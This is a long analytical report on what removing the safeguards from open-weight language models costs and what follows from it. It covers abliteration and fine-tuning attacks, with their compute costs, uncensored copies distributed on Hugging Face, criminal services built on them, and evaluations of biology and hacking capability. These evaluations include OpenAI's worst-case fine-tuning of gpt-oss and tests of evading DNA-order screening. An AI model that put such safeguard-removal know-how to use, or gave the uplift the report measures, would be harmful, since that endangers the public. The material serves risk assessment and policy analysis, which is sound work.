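In an experiment that Young cites, a model's rate of complying with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47 after abliteration, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. If we multiply willingness by skill, as in the Safety Gap study, the product rises fivefold, from 0.046 to 0.235, and nearly all of that increase comes from willingness. Abliteration therefore greatly helps someone whose requests the original model always refused, but adds very little for someone who had already found a way to get answers. In another study that Young describes, abliterated programming models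 complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into code, but how often they succeeded still depended on their size.

The 51 examples in the Safety Gap study taught the models no biology. Making a model better at a dangerous task requires examples of the task done well, which few people have for the most dangerous tasks. It also requires experts who can tell correct answers from merely plausible ones, and enough computing power for repeated training runs. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was therefore a serious research project, even though weakening the same model's refusals costs about $9.

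Tse and colleagues sort potential users of a powerful open-weight model into four groups. The last column of the table applies the entry-cost formula to each group.

| Group | What they can do | What they can manage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with ready-made software and published tricks | Running |
| Skilled developers | Use one server and public tools to train or edit a model | Removal |
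| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model and build systems around it | Removal and some adaptation |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Adaptation close to the developer's own limit |

The argument that low costs widen access to dangerous capabilities is therefore strongest when the public model already has the capability, because an attacker then only needs to remove the safeguards, which many people can do. If the model still needs substantial adaptation, the cost depends on scarce expertise and data, and the few-dollar figures for removing safeguards are almost no help in estimating it.

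### Fine-tuning attacks on closed services

Qi and colleagues reported overriding the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's programming interface for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on the open-weight Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is the evidence behind Gomes's objection that restricting open weights leaves some closed models vulnerable. Tse and colleagues also accept that customers can override the guardrails of hosted models by fine-tuning them.

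The objection is fair against the assumption that closed models are safe, but closed and open releases still differ. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model before the customer uses it, and run separate filters on its answers. It can also stop offering fine-tuning for its strongest models. Most importantly, the customer never receives the weights, so a company that discovers the attack can delete the altered model. The attack does show that a closed service loses much of the advantage of being closed if it doesn't supervise fine-tuning.

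### What size adds to the cost

Most of the measurements above concern models that fit on one chip or one server. Larger models are harder to change. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight Nvidia H100 chips, on which their software could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters. For the 405-billion-parameter model, they had to write a separate training program that stored the weights in compressed form. The program worked, but they never managed to produce a good abliterated version of the model. They used the same server as for the smaller models, so they needed engineering skill more than a larger budget.

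Removing safeguards is also feasible for models with as many as a trillion parameters. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), a paper from a security company, reports altering 24 models of up to that size with eight H200 chips. The work took about 600 chip-hours in all, an average of 25 per model, or about $60 each at the price used earlier. The models' MMLU scores fell by at most 0.028, although the method did not work well on a few of them.

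Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly three times as large as the biggest of those models. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill three servers of the kind Hadetskyi and colleagues used. If removing its safeguards took six such servers 20 hours, including failed attempts, it would use 960 chip-hours and cost $2,400 at $2.50 per chip-hour. These figures are only illustrative, and a team without experience of linking servers together might spend several times as much. Even $20,000 would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model, though it would be too expensive for most individuals working alone.

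Only one capable team has to remove a model's safeguards for many people to use the result. If the team spends $2,400 and a thousand people use the modified model, removal has cost $2.40 per user. The team may not have to share the whole model, because according to *Badllama 3*, the changes to a Llama 3 model fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies. For most users, the cost of removal then depends less on the price of computing than on whether someone has already published a modified version.

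## Modified models without safeguards on public model hubs

Most people who want a model without refusals no longer have to make one, because they can download one that someone else has modified. These are copies of open-weight models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, that have been changed to answer most of the requests the originals refuse. Their makers usually label them "uncensored" or "abliterated" and upload them to Hugging Face, which also hosts the originals. Users can word their requests plainly and don't need a jailbreak.

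### Who makes them and why

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that most makers of modified models seem to be individuals or small teams, judging by the names of their pages. Some want to do research. Abliteration came from a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who were studying what makes a model refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Arditi now feels "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models. Experts told NPR that security researchers use models without refusals to imitate attackers, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist plots (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News).

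Others are annoyed by needless refusals or object to them on principle. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards calls safety training "censorship" and complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

Makers of uncensored models advertise them for sex and fiction far more often than for crime. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the tags and descriptions on model pages to sort 11,598 models they classed as uncensored. They found 3,446 offered for erotic role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling, 413 for offensive cybersecurity and 5,056 for uncensored content in general, with some models in several categories. These labels show what the makers intended, but a fraudster can also use a model made for writing novels.

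### From the hub to a laptop

Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can use a modified model because other people have already done the difficult work. One person removes the model's refusals, and another, possibly a stranger, compresses the result and uploads it in a convenient format. The user can then chat with the model offline in a free desktop program.

The most common model size in Sokhansanj's survey was 8.1 billion parameters. Compressing such a model to 4 bits per parameter shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Many of the compressed copies use GGUF, a file format for home computers that lets a program use main memory when the graphics card has too little.

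The hub also lets people download modified models with some privacy. Original developers may require people to log in before downloading, but Sokhansanj notes that third-party copies often don't. However, the Safety Gap study found that removing the safeguards from a laptop-sized model exposes less knowledge, because the model has less to begin with.

### How Sokhansanj counted them

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", then removed duplicates and anything that did not generate text. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, from 1,303 accounts. These repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million of one popular Qwen model.

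The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also match models that still refuse dangerous requests. The search would miss modified models whose names and descriptions contain none of the terms. The total is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many models people advertise this way, but not an exact count of models without safeguards.

A few accounts supply most of the downloads. Of 1,303 accounts, the top five had 60.6% of downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. One account, apparently run by a single person, held 1,593 repositories and had 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj describes several of the largest accounts as belonging to individuals who routinely convert and host models, so a leading distributor may not have removed refusals from any model itself.

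GGUF was the most common format, appearing in at least 53.5% of the repositories. Yet repositories that declared some form of compression had only 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj infers that many people download uncompressed versions to modify them further, and that compressed copies mainly serve people who only want to run a finished model. The download figures may exaggerate this pattern, because he counted any model with no stated compression as uncompressed.

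Makers also build on the best new releases. About half of the repositories derived from Llama, but the Qwen family's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Growth had slowed by the end of the survey, which Sokhansanj attributes to fewer notable new models to modify.

### How the models answered

Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not vary consistently with model size, and one model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than many larger ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were nonsense or errors.

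The result shows that the labels are mostly accurate. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the requests ranged from fraud to a poem praising Tibetan independence, which Chinese rules forbid but most countries would consider harmless. Sokhansanj also tested only a few of the modified models alongside their originals, so part of the gap may come from differences between the underlying models. He recorded whether a model tried to help but didn't assess the quality of its help.

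A test focused on terrorism had similar results. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) reports that his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two were publicly available modified models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the responses were outright refusals.

### How *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found uncensored models

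Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models, including those their makers had not labelled as such, by tracing the models and data they came from. A model's page often lists its parent model and training data. The researchers used these links to build a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets. They labelled 2,436 of the models from their descriptions, half as censored and half as uncensored, then trained a program to infer the status of the rest from each model's description and its neighbours in the network. A model is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored model and its maker trained it on data with the refusals removed.

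The program was right 98.9% of the time on models with known labels, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. The researchers also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models the program had classed as uncensored. Those models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, while 22 censored models answered 23%.

### Use in criminal services

The same researchers looked for services that run on such models. They found 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text, identified the underlying models of 65, and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Some offered more than one kind of service:

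| Service | Applications |
|---|---|
| Erotic role-play | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Hacking help and malicious code | 10 |
| Adult storytelling | 8 |

Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and adult stories as malicious, although such fiction for adults is legal in many countries. The ten hacking services are better evidence of criminal use, though some of their customers may be professional security testers. Most of the 52 applications also offered censored or closed models, so their operators did not depend entirely on uncensored ones. Nearly half broke a licence that forbids commercial use.

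The clearest harm came from a role-play service that had more than 14,000 active users and ran two uncensored public models under new names. It reportedly hosted prompts for role-play involving child sexual abuse. The operator had banned such prompts and begun to delete them, but some users tried to get around the ban.

The researchers narrowed 16,106 listings on three underground forums to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve experienced users explained how to set up a private one. This shows that criminals know about these models and teach each other to use them. But 32 listings are not many, and an advertisement does not show that the product worked or that anyone used it to commit a crime.

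### Why the counts differ

Journalists and a toolmaker published further counts in 2026, and the totals look hard to reconcile.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,598 | July 2025 | Models inferred to be uncensored, including compressed copies | Lin and colleagues |
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models that matched any of 18 search terms | Sokhansanj |
| Over 3,500 | May 2026 | Models made with one removal tool | The tool's developer, in The Irish Times |
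| Over 6,000 | 2026 | Abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 | WXXI News |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels for removed safeguards | Stokel-Walker |

Sokhansanj worked separately from Lin and colleagues, and both explained their methods in detail. The figures from WXXI News and Stokel-Walker are independent of anyone who makes the models. But all four sources depend on what uploaders wrote on the same website, so agreement between them would not prove much. The toolmaker's count is his own claim, and he benefits from looking popular. According to The Irish Times, he also claims 13 million downloads of models made with his tool. The 3,500 models he counts probably overlap heavily with the 6,000 abliterated ones, so adding the two figures would count many models twice.

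Compressed copies explain much of the difference between the totals. They make up 8,647 (74.5%) of the 11,598 models Lin and colleagues found, leaving 2,951 others. The researchers attributed only 548 models to abliteration, probably in part because they classed compressed copies of abliterated models as compressed. If three-quarters of the 6,000 abliterated models now on Hugging Face are also compressed copies, about 1,500 are separate modifications.

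The largest total also includes unmodified models. Seven of the ten most downloaded are original releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. These seven had 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the total implied by the study's average of 15,461 downloads per model. They may well answer harmful requests, but they are not evidence that people are removing safeguards.

The tenfold rise that NPR reported covers only one method, abliteration. Sokhansanj's broader search had already found more than 8,000 models in 2025, so part of the rise reflects a move to abliteration from older methods. Abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those modified in other ways, according to research that NPR cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

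### What downloads leave out

Download figures are even less informative than counts of models. Hugging Face publishes total downloads for each repository but not the number of distinct users. Someone who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning and fetches the same model adds 365 downloads a year, but the role-play service could have served all its 14,000 users from one download of each model. The totals of 13 million and 43.1 million therefore do not provide even a rough estimate of the number of people.

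Download counts don't show why people download a model or whether they use it to cause harm. A download by a novelist counts the same as one by a security tester or a fraudster, even if the person never opens the file. Some repositories hide their download counts, and Sokhansanj could find none for 9.7% of his sample.

Some people now use modified models without downloading anything. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that sells access to models. In September 2026, SC Media (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report about a company that offers modified versions of GLM-5.3 through a web browser or programming interface. A co-founder said he wanted to let defenders "move as fast as possible", while critics warned of misuse.

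Customers of a hosted service do not need their own server, so they can use models too large to run themselves. Hadley fears that somebody will run one of the most capable models, with its safeguards removed, from a country with permissive laws. Investigators could at least look for the operator of such a service, who might keep records.

### Evidence of harm

Documented cases of serious harm from modified models are scarce, and NPR calls the evidence anecdotal. Two cases show interest in criminal use but not a completed crime. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls was recommended a tool for removing safeguards.

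Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. Hadley cites these cases to show that terrorists are adopting AI, but they involved at least 11 different tools, and he does not say that any case involved a modified model.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because no company has a record of how a private model is used. Police can still find such a model on a seized computer, so if criminals were using them widely, cases should eventually appear in court. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, so this may take a while.

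Hadley also argues that models with their safeguards removed suit terrorists, who prefer cheap, simple tools. The argument is a good reason to expect misuse, but it is not evidence that misuse has occurred.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement these models give users than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, and that this could push an isolated person further towards violence. If Hunter is right, even small models with little knowledge of weapons could cause harm, and tests of dangerous capability would not detect this risk.

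### What hubs and lawmakers have done

Hugging Face's rules concern the purpose of content. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside summary, uploaders must first reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce sexual material about children or material that supports terrorism. ConductAtlas also quotes the policy as prohibiting content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems". A model without refusals does not automatically break these rules, because its maker may have had no such purpose.

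Hugging Face relies heavily on users to point out violations. According to its *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. In the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, staff describe weighing the competing considerations in each context. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the models they identified carried the site's "not for all audiences" label, which warns users but does not prevent downloads.

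In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same maker stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other makers that openly advertised hacking also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. If enforcement depends on the advertised purpose, a maker can comply by renaming the model without changing its weights.

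GitHub, which hosts much of the software for modifying models, makes a similar distinction. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

On 22 April, NCITE (2026) showed members of the US Congress what AI models produce without their safeguards, and it gave another demonstration in September, shortly before the anniversary of the 2001 attacks. Anyone can find thousands of these models on a mainstream website that Nvidia has agreed to buy, although Representative Andy Ogles said after the April session that the software was available on "kind of the black market".

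An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and a classified process for assessing their cyber abilities. Neither would cover a copy that someone modifies after release. Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. He would also give duties to model hubs and to companies that run models for customers, which could check who is using models without safeguards on a large scale.

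### Whether removing a listing helps

Copies of these models soon appear on other hubs. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other hubs. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, had 1,670 of them, although Sokhansanj says that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. The developer of the removal tool told NPR that he is preparing to keep the tool available if hubs take down abliterated models.

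When one hub bans a type of model, users can move it to another. After pressure from payment processors, the hub Civitai banned image models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban might have achieved more if both hubs had enforced it.

Hugging Face has some influence over access to modified models, because the 20 largest accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj recorded. Closing those accounts would mainly deter casual users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone creates a separate risk.

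Removal should be most useful for the largest models, which few people can modify and which are expensive to store and slow to copy. A compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 350 times as much space as a compressed 8-billion-parameter model. One maker already advertises an unrestricted version on Hugging Face. A hub that removes such a file within hours may prevent many of the copies that would otherwise keep it available. To act that quickly, the hub would have to check large uploads itself instead of waiting for a complaint.

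## Whether released models give dangerous help in biology

A model with its refusals removed will answer almost any question about a virus. Its answers help an attacker only if they are correct and the attacker can follow them in a laboratory. Researchers know much more about whether the answers are correct than about whether an attacker could follow them, because testing a model on exam questions takes hours, while a laboratory trial takes months.

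OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is still the fullest account of what a skilled attacker could get from one released model. Later studies cover much stronger models but mostly test them unmodified.

### How OpenAI looked for the worst case

OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into. Its researchers assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker might, using the same system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

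The researchers first removed the model's refusals, after which it declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web as it worked, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing greatly improves biology scores. The training material included public and private question sets, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (the written instructions for an experiment). For hacking, they gave the model a command line, a web browser and 264 practice challenges.

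The biology comparison included three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also included a version of o3 that does not refuse, because OpenAI used o3 as its reference for staying below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

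### The results in biology

The researchers used four main tests. The expert scores in the table come from different methods. For example, the 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 54% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that people seldom write down | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
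| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon free response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Lower | Above all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert score. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, which suggests that the model already had much of the apparently new ability. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

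SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points lower than OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI's paper reports that the fine-tuned version scored one point higher. By either figure, the two models are practically equal on that test.

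OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the other open-weight models. The comparison therefore overstates gpt-oss's lead over them, and the smaller true lead strengthens the company's claim that the release added little. For the same reason, the study did not establish how dangerous Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 could become if an attacker fine-tuned them in the same way.

The researchers may still have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. They acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple, and that someone could try teaching the model biology from documents OpenAI had filtered out. Taking the most common of many answers from the model did not help.

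### The results in hacking

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without hints.

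Removing gpt-oss's refusals could not improve its performance on these tasks, because it had never refused them. Browsing didn't help much either, since the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. A model that is better at long tasks in general would make fewer of these mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about later models.

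OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### What METR's review left unsettled

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published, and it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should release the model.

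The review improved the experiment. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR counted eight. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added the exercises in finding protocol errors, which addressed METR's request for training closer to ProtocolQA.

METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on it. If that judgement was wrong, a model could score below o3 and still be dangerous. OpenAI's newer troubleshooting test gives the judgement some support, since o3 scored below the experts there too.

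The sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI clearly define what makes a model High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes such decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but without the thresholds they cannot check whether either model fell below them.

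METR also points out a risk that the study left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. An attacker could then download that model and skip the most expensive part of the adaptation. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had a large budget but could not build on others' work, so the study may underestimate the capabilities that well-meaning developers could together make available.

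### Inkling and the open-weight models of 2026

Thinking Machines judged that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, based partly on its own worst-case fine-tuning. A competitor has since published figures that help show what that comparison means in biology.

Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company ran Beam and 12 other open models through SecureBio's tests three times each. In three of the four knowledge tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select every correct one and no others. A random guess has about a 7% chance of being right when there are four statements (15 possible combinations) and about a 0.1% chance when there are ten (1,023 combinations). In the fourth test, the models write out answers to research problems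 that require rare expert knowledge.

SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 in April, and the table includes its scores for comparison.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | No comparable figure |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% | 64.7% |
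| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the full virology test, which includes questions with images that Reflection left out. The two organisations may also have used different releases of the other tests, and they graded the written answers differently. These differences alone may explain a gap of three or four points between an open and a closed model, but the lead over the experts is much too large for them to explain.

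Inkling came second in virology, with 55.5%, and scored 51.8% in molecular biology. Thinking Machines was therefore right that Inkling resembles other open-weight models, but those models answer such questions far better than the experts who took the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% in virology. On the pathogen test, the smaller V4.1-Flash scored 60% and the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. Those 13 included gpt-oss-120b, so a model that fits on a single data-centre card also beats the expert reference.

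Reflection also gave the models two practical tasks on a computer. The first was to plan how to order a DNA sequence in pieces that a laboratory could put back together. Eleven of the 13 models succeeded at least once on all ten sequences. The second was to get sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The models did worse on this task, and Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when counting only the best of its three attempts at each sequence. Someone running a private model can try as often as they like, but they would need to recognise which attempt was best. Reflection ordered no DNA, so the scores do not show that a real supplier would have accepted any of these orders.

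The figures have other weaknesses. Reflection markets itself partly on how Beam compares with the models it tested. Three of those models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, made up the panel that graded the written answers, including their own. Reflection also tested the models as released, so refusals lowered some scores. Malicious fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's study, might have raised them.

Reflection classed Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", although Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test. Reflection points out that answering questions is not the same as helping someone succeed in a laboratory. This is true, but a developer could use that argument alone to justify releasing a model with a perfect score. How much weight the argument deserves depends on what people do with a model's help.

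### What GLM-5.2 was willing to do

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested whether GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its July break-in, could and would help with hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays SaferAI's main findings from TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful purposes.

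The US government's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded how willing the model was to answer and how specific its answers were, but did not check whether they were correct.

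How the testers phrased their requests may explain much of the difference. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the practical tasks that required it to develop an attack on a piece of software. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, so a model that refuses mainly when a request states a malicious purpose would accept many of them too.

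SaferAI's finding on capability matters more for an open-weight model than its finding on refusals, though the refusals finding is more striking. Even if the model had refused every dangerous request, its refusals would not have lasted long after release, whereas every copy keeps the model's ability in biology.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) included the internet-only group that the 2023 pandemic study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet only, on laboratory tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus.

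Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the effect of the models is uncertain. A rough 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better. So even if models almost doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to nearly 13%, a trial of this size might not have detected it.

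The researchers then pooled the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to work with. They estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices succeeded at a task without a model, an effect of 1.4 would raise that to 42%, and the ends of the interval would give 22% and 79%. The data are therefore compatible with the model hindering novices, making no difference, or helping a great deal. The researchers also had not committed to this analysis before the trial. Such post hoc analyses deserve less trust, because there are many ways to pool the data and some will look more favourable by chance.

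If the 1.4-fold improvement were accurate and applied to every task, it would compound across tasks. If a sequence had three steps, each with a 40% chance of success, 6.4% of people would finish. Raising each chance to 56% would let 17.6% finish, which is more than the rough interval for completion allows. The true effect may be smaller, or the models may have helped mostly with tasks that were not the main obstacle.

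The trial makes it very unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists. About 95% of the people who had access to them still failed. This is the best evidence for the claim that released models remained below a dangerous level at that time, and it is stronger than any exam score because it measured hands-on work.

The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026. The novices did their work in the summer of 2025, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or any of the newer models in Reflection's comparison, and people have had more practice in using models since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current models. But exam scores were already high when it took place. OpenAI's o3 had outscored the experts on three of four biology tests, and that level of knowledge was not enough to get most beginners through the laboratory work. Higher scores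 would not necessarily get them through it if what they lacked was manual skill or the ability to notice that something had gone wrong.

The trial also leaves out people with training. A graduate student who can already handle cells and viruses may be stuck on which method to use or how to order the steps, which is where a model's knowledge would be most useful. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the pre-release GPT-5.5 and a sibling version. In one case, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. SecureBio judged from these conversations, without measuring the effect, that the model's tendency to withhold practical detail would limit its help to novices, but that its high-level guidance might still help experienced people. A user could remove that tendency from an open-weight model.

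### Whether open models have reached the level OpenAI calls High

In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. ChatGPT agent is a closed product that can browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* presents the decision as a precaution. OpenAI was no longer confident enough to assume that the product couldn't help a novice cause severe harm, though it did not claim to have shown that it could. By December the precaution was routine, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models" and released it with the safeguards it uses for the rest of the GPT-5 family.

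Critics of open release can argue from this that if OpenAI thought a model of a certain ability needed special safeguards, and anyone can now download a model of equal ability, then the public has a model without the safeguards it needs.

Open models have probably reached that ability, at least in knowledge. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT agent. Kimi K3, which is newer, outscored every other open model in Reflection's tests of molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. It still trails OpenAI's best models on rare expert knowledge. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% in Reflection's test, while SecureBio reports 56.2% for GPT-5.2, not counting the questions it refused.

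The match is not exact, however. CAISI's overall rating covers programming, mathematics, hacking and general science, with little that is specific to biology. Reflection did not include ChatGPT agent in its comparison. Much of OpenAI's concern about ChatGPT agent was that it combined knowledge with tools, whereas most of the scores for open models come from questions they answered without tools. People who download a model can add a browser and other tools, but how well it then performs depends on the model and their skill.

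It is also hard to say what a model must do to count as High. OpenAI's o3 seemed to fall below the threshold because of its score on the ProtocolQA test. But OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on that test, compared with 54% for experts, and by then the company was treating its recent models as High. Scoring below the experts would therefore not show that a new open-weight model is below the threshold.

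The bigger problem for the critics' argument is that OpenAI applied the label as a precaution. If Kimi K3 matches a model that OpenAI treated as High, nobody can confidently rule out that Kimi K3 would help a novice build a biological weapon, but the match does not show that it would. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models of about the same age as ChatGPT agent, which suggests that OpenAI may have been more cautious than it needed to be in July 2025.

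A closed developer can be this cautious because it can relax its safeguards later if better evidence shows that the danger was exaggerated. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish or hold back. If it holds back whenever it cannot rule out serious help, it will probably have to withhold most strong models from now on. Zhang notes that Anthropic expects that ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". If the developer instead publishes until somebody demonstrates serious help, little will stop it from publishing, because demonstrating such help requires a laboratory trial that takes longer than the gap between releases.

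The first rule is easier to defend for biology. Withholding a model by mistake would deprive researchers and businesses of a better model for some months, whereas releasing one by mistake is permanent and could contribute to a pandemic. The rule is harder to defend for a model that only equals Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, since anyone who wants that level of help can already get it.

OpenAI's researchers wrote in the gpt-oss study that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought that to keep releasing weights safely, developers would probably need new methods that prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need much better defences against biological threats.

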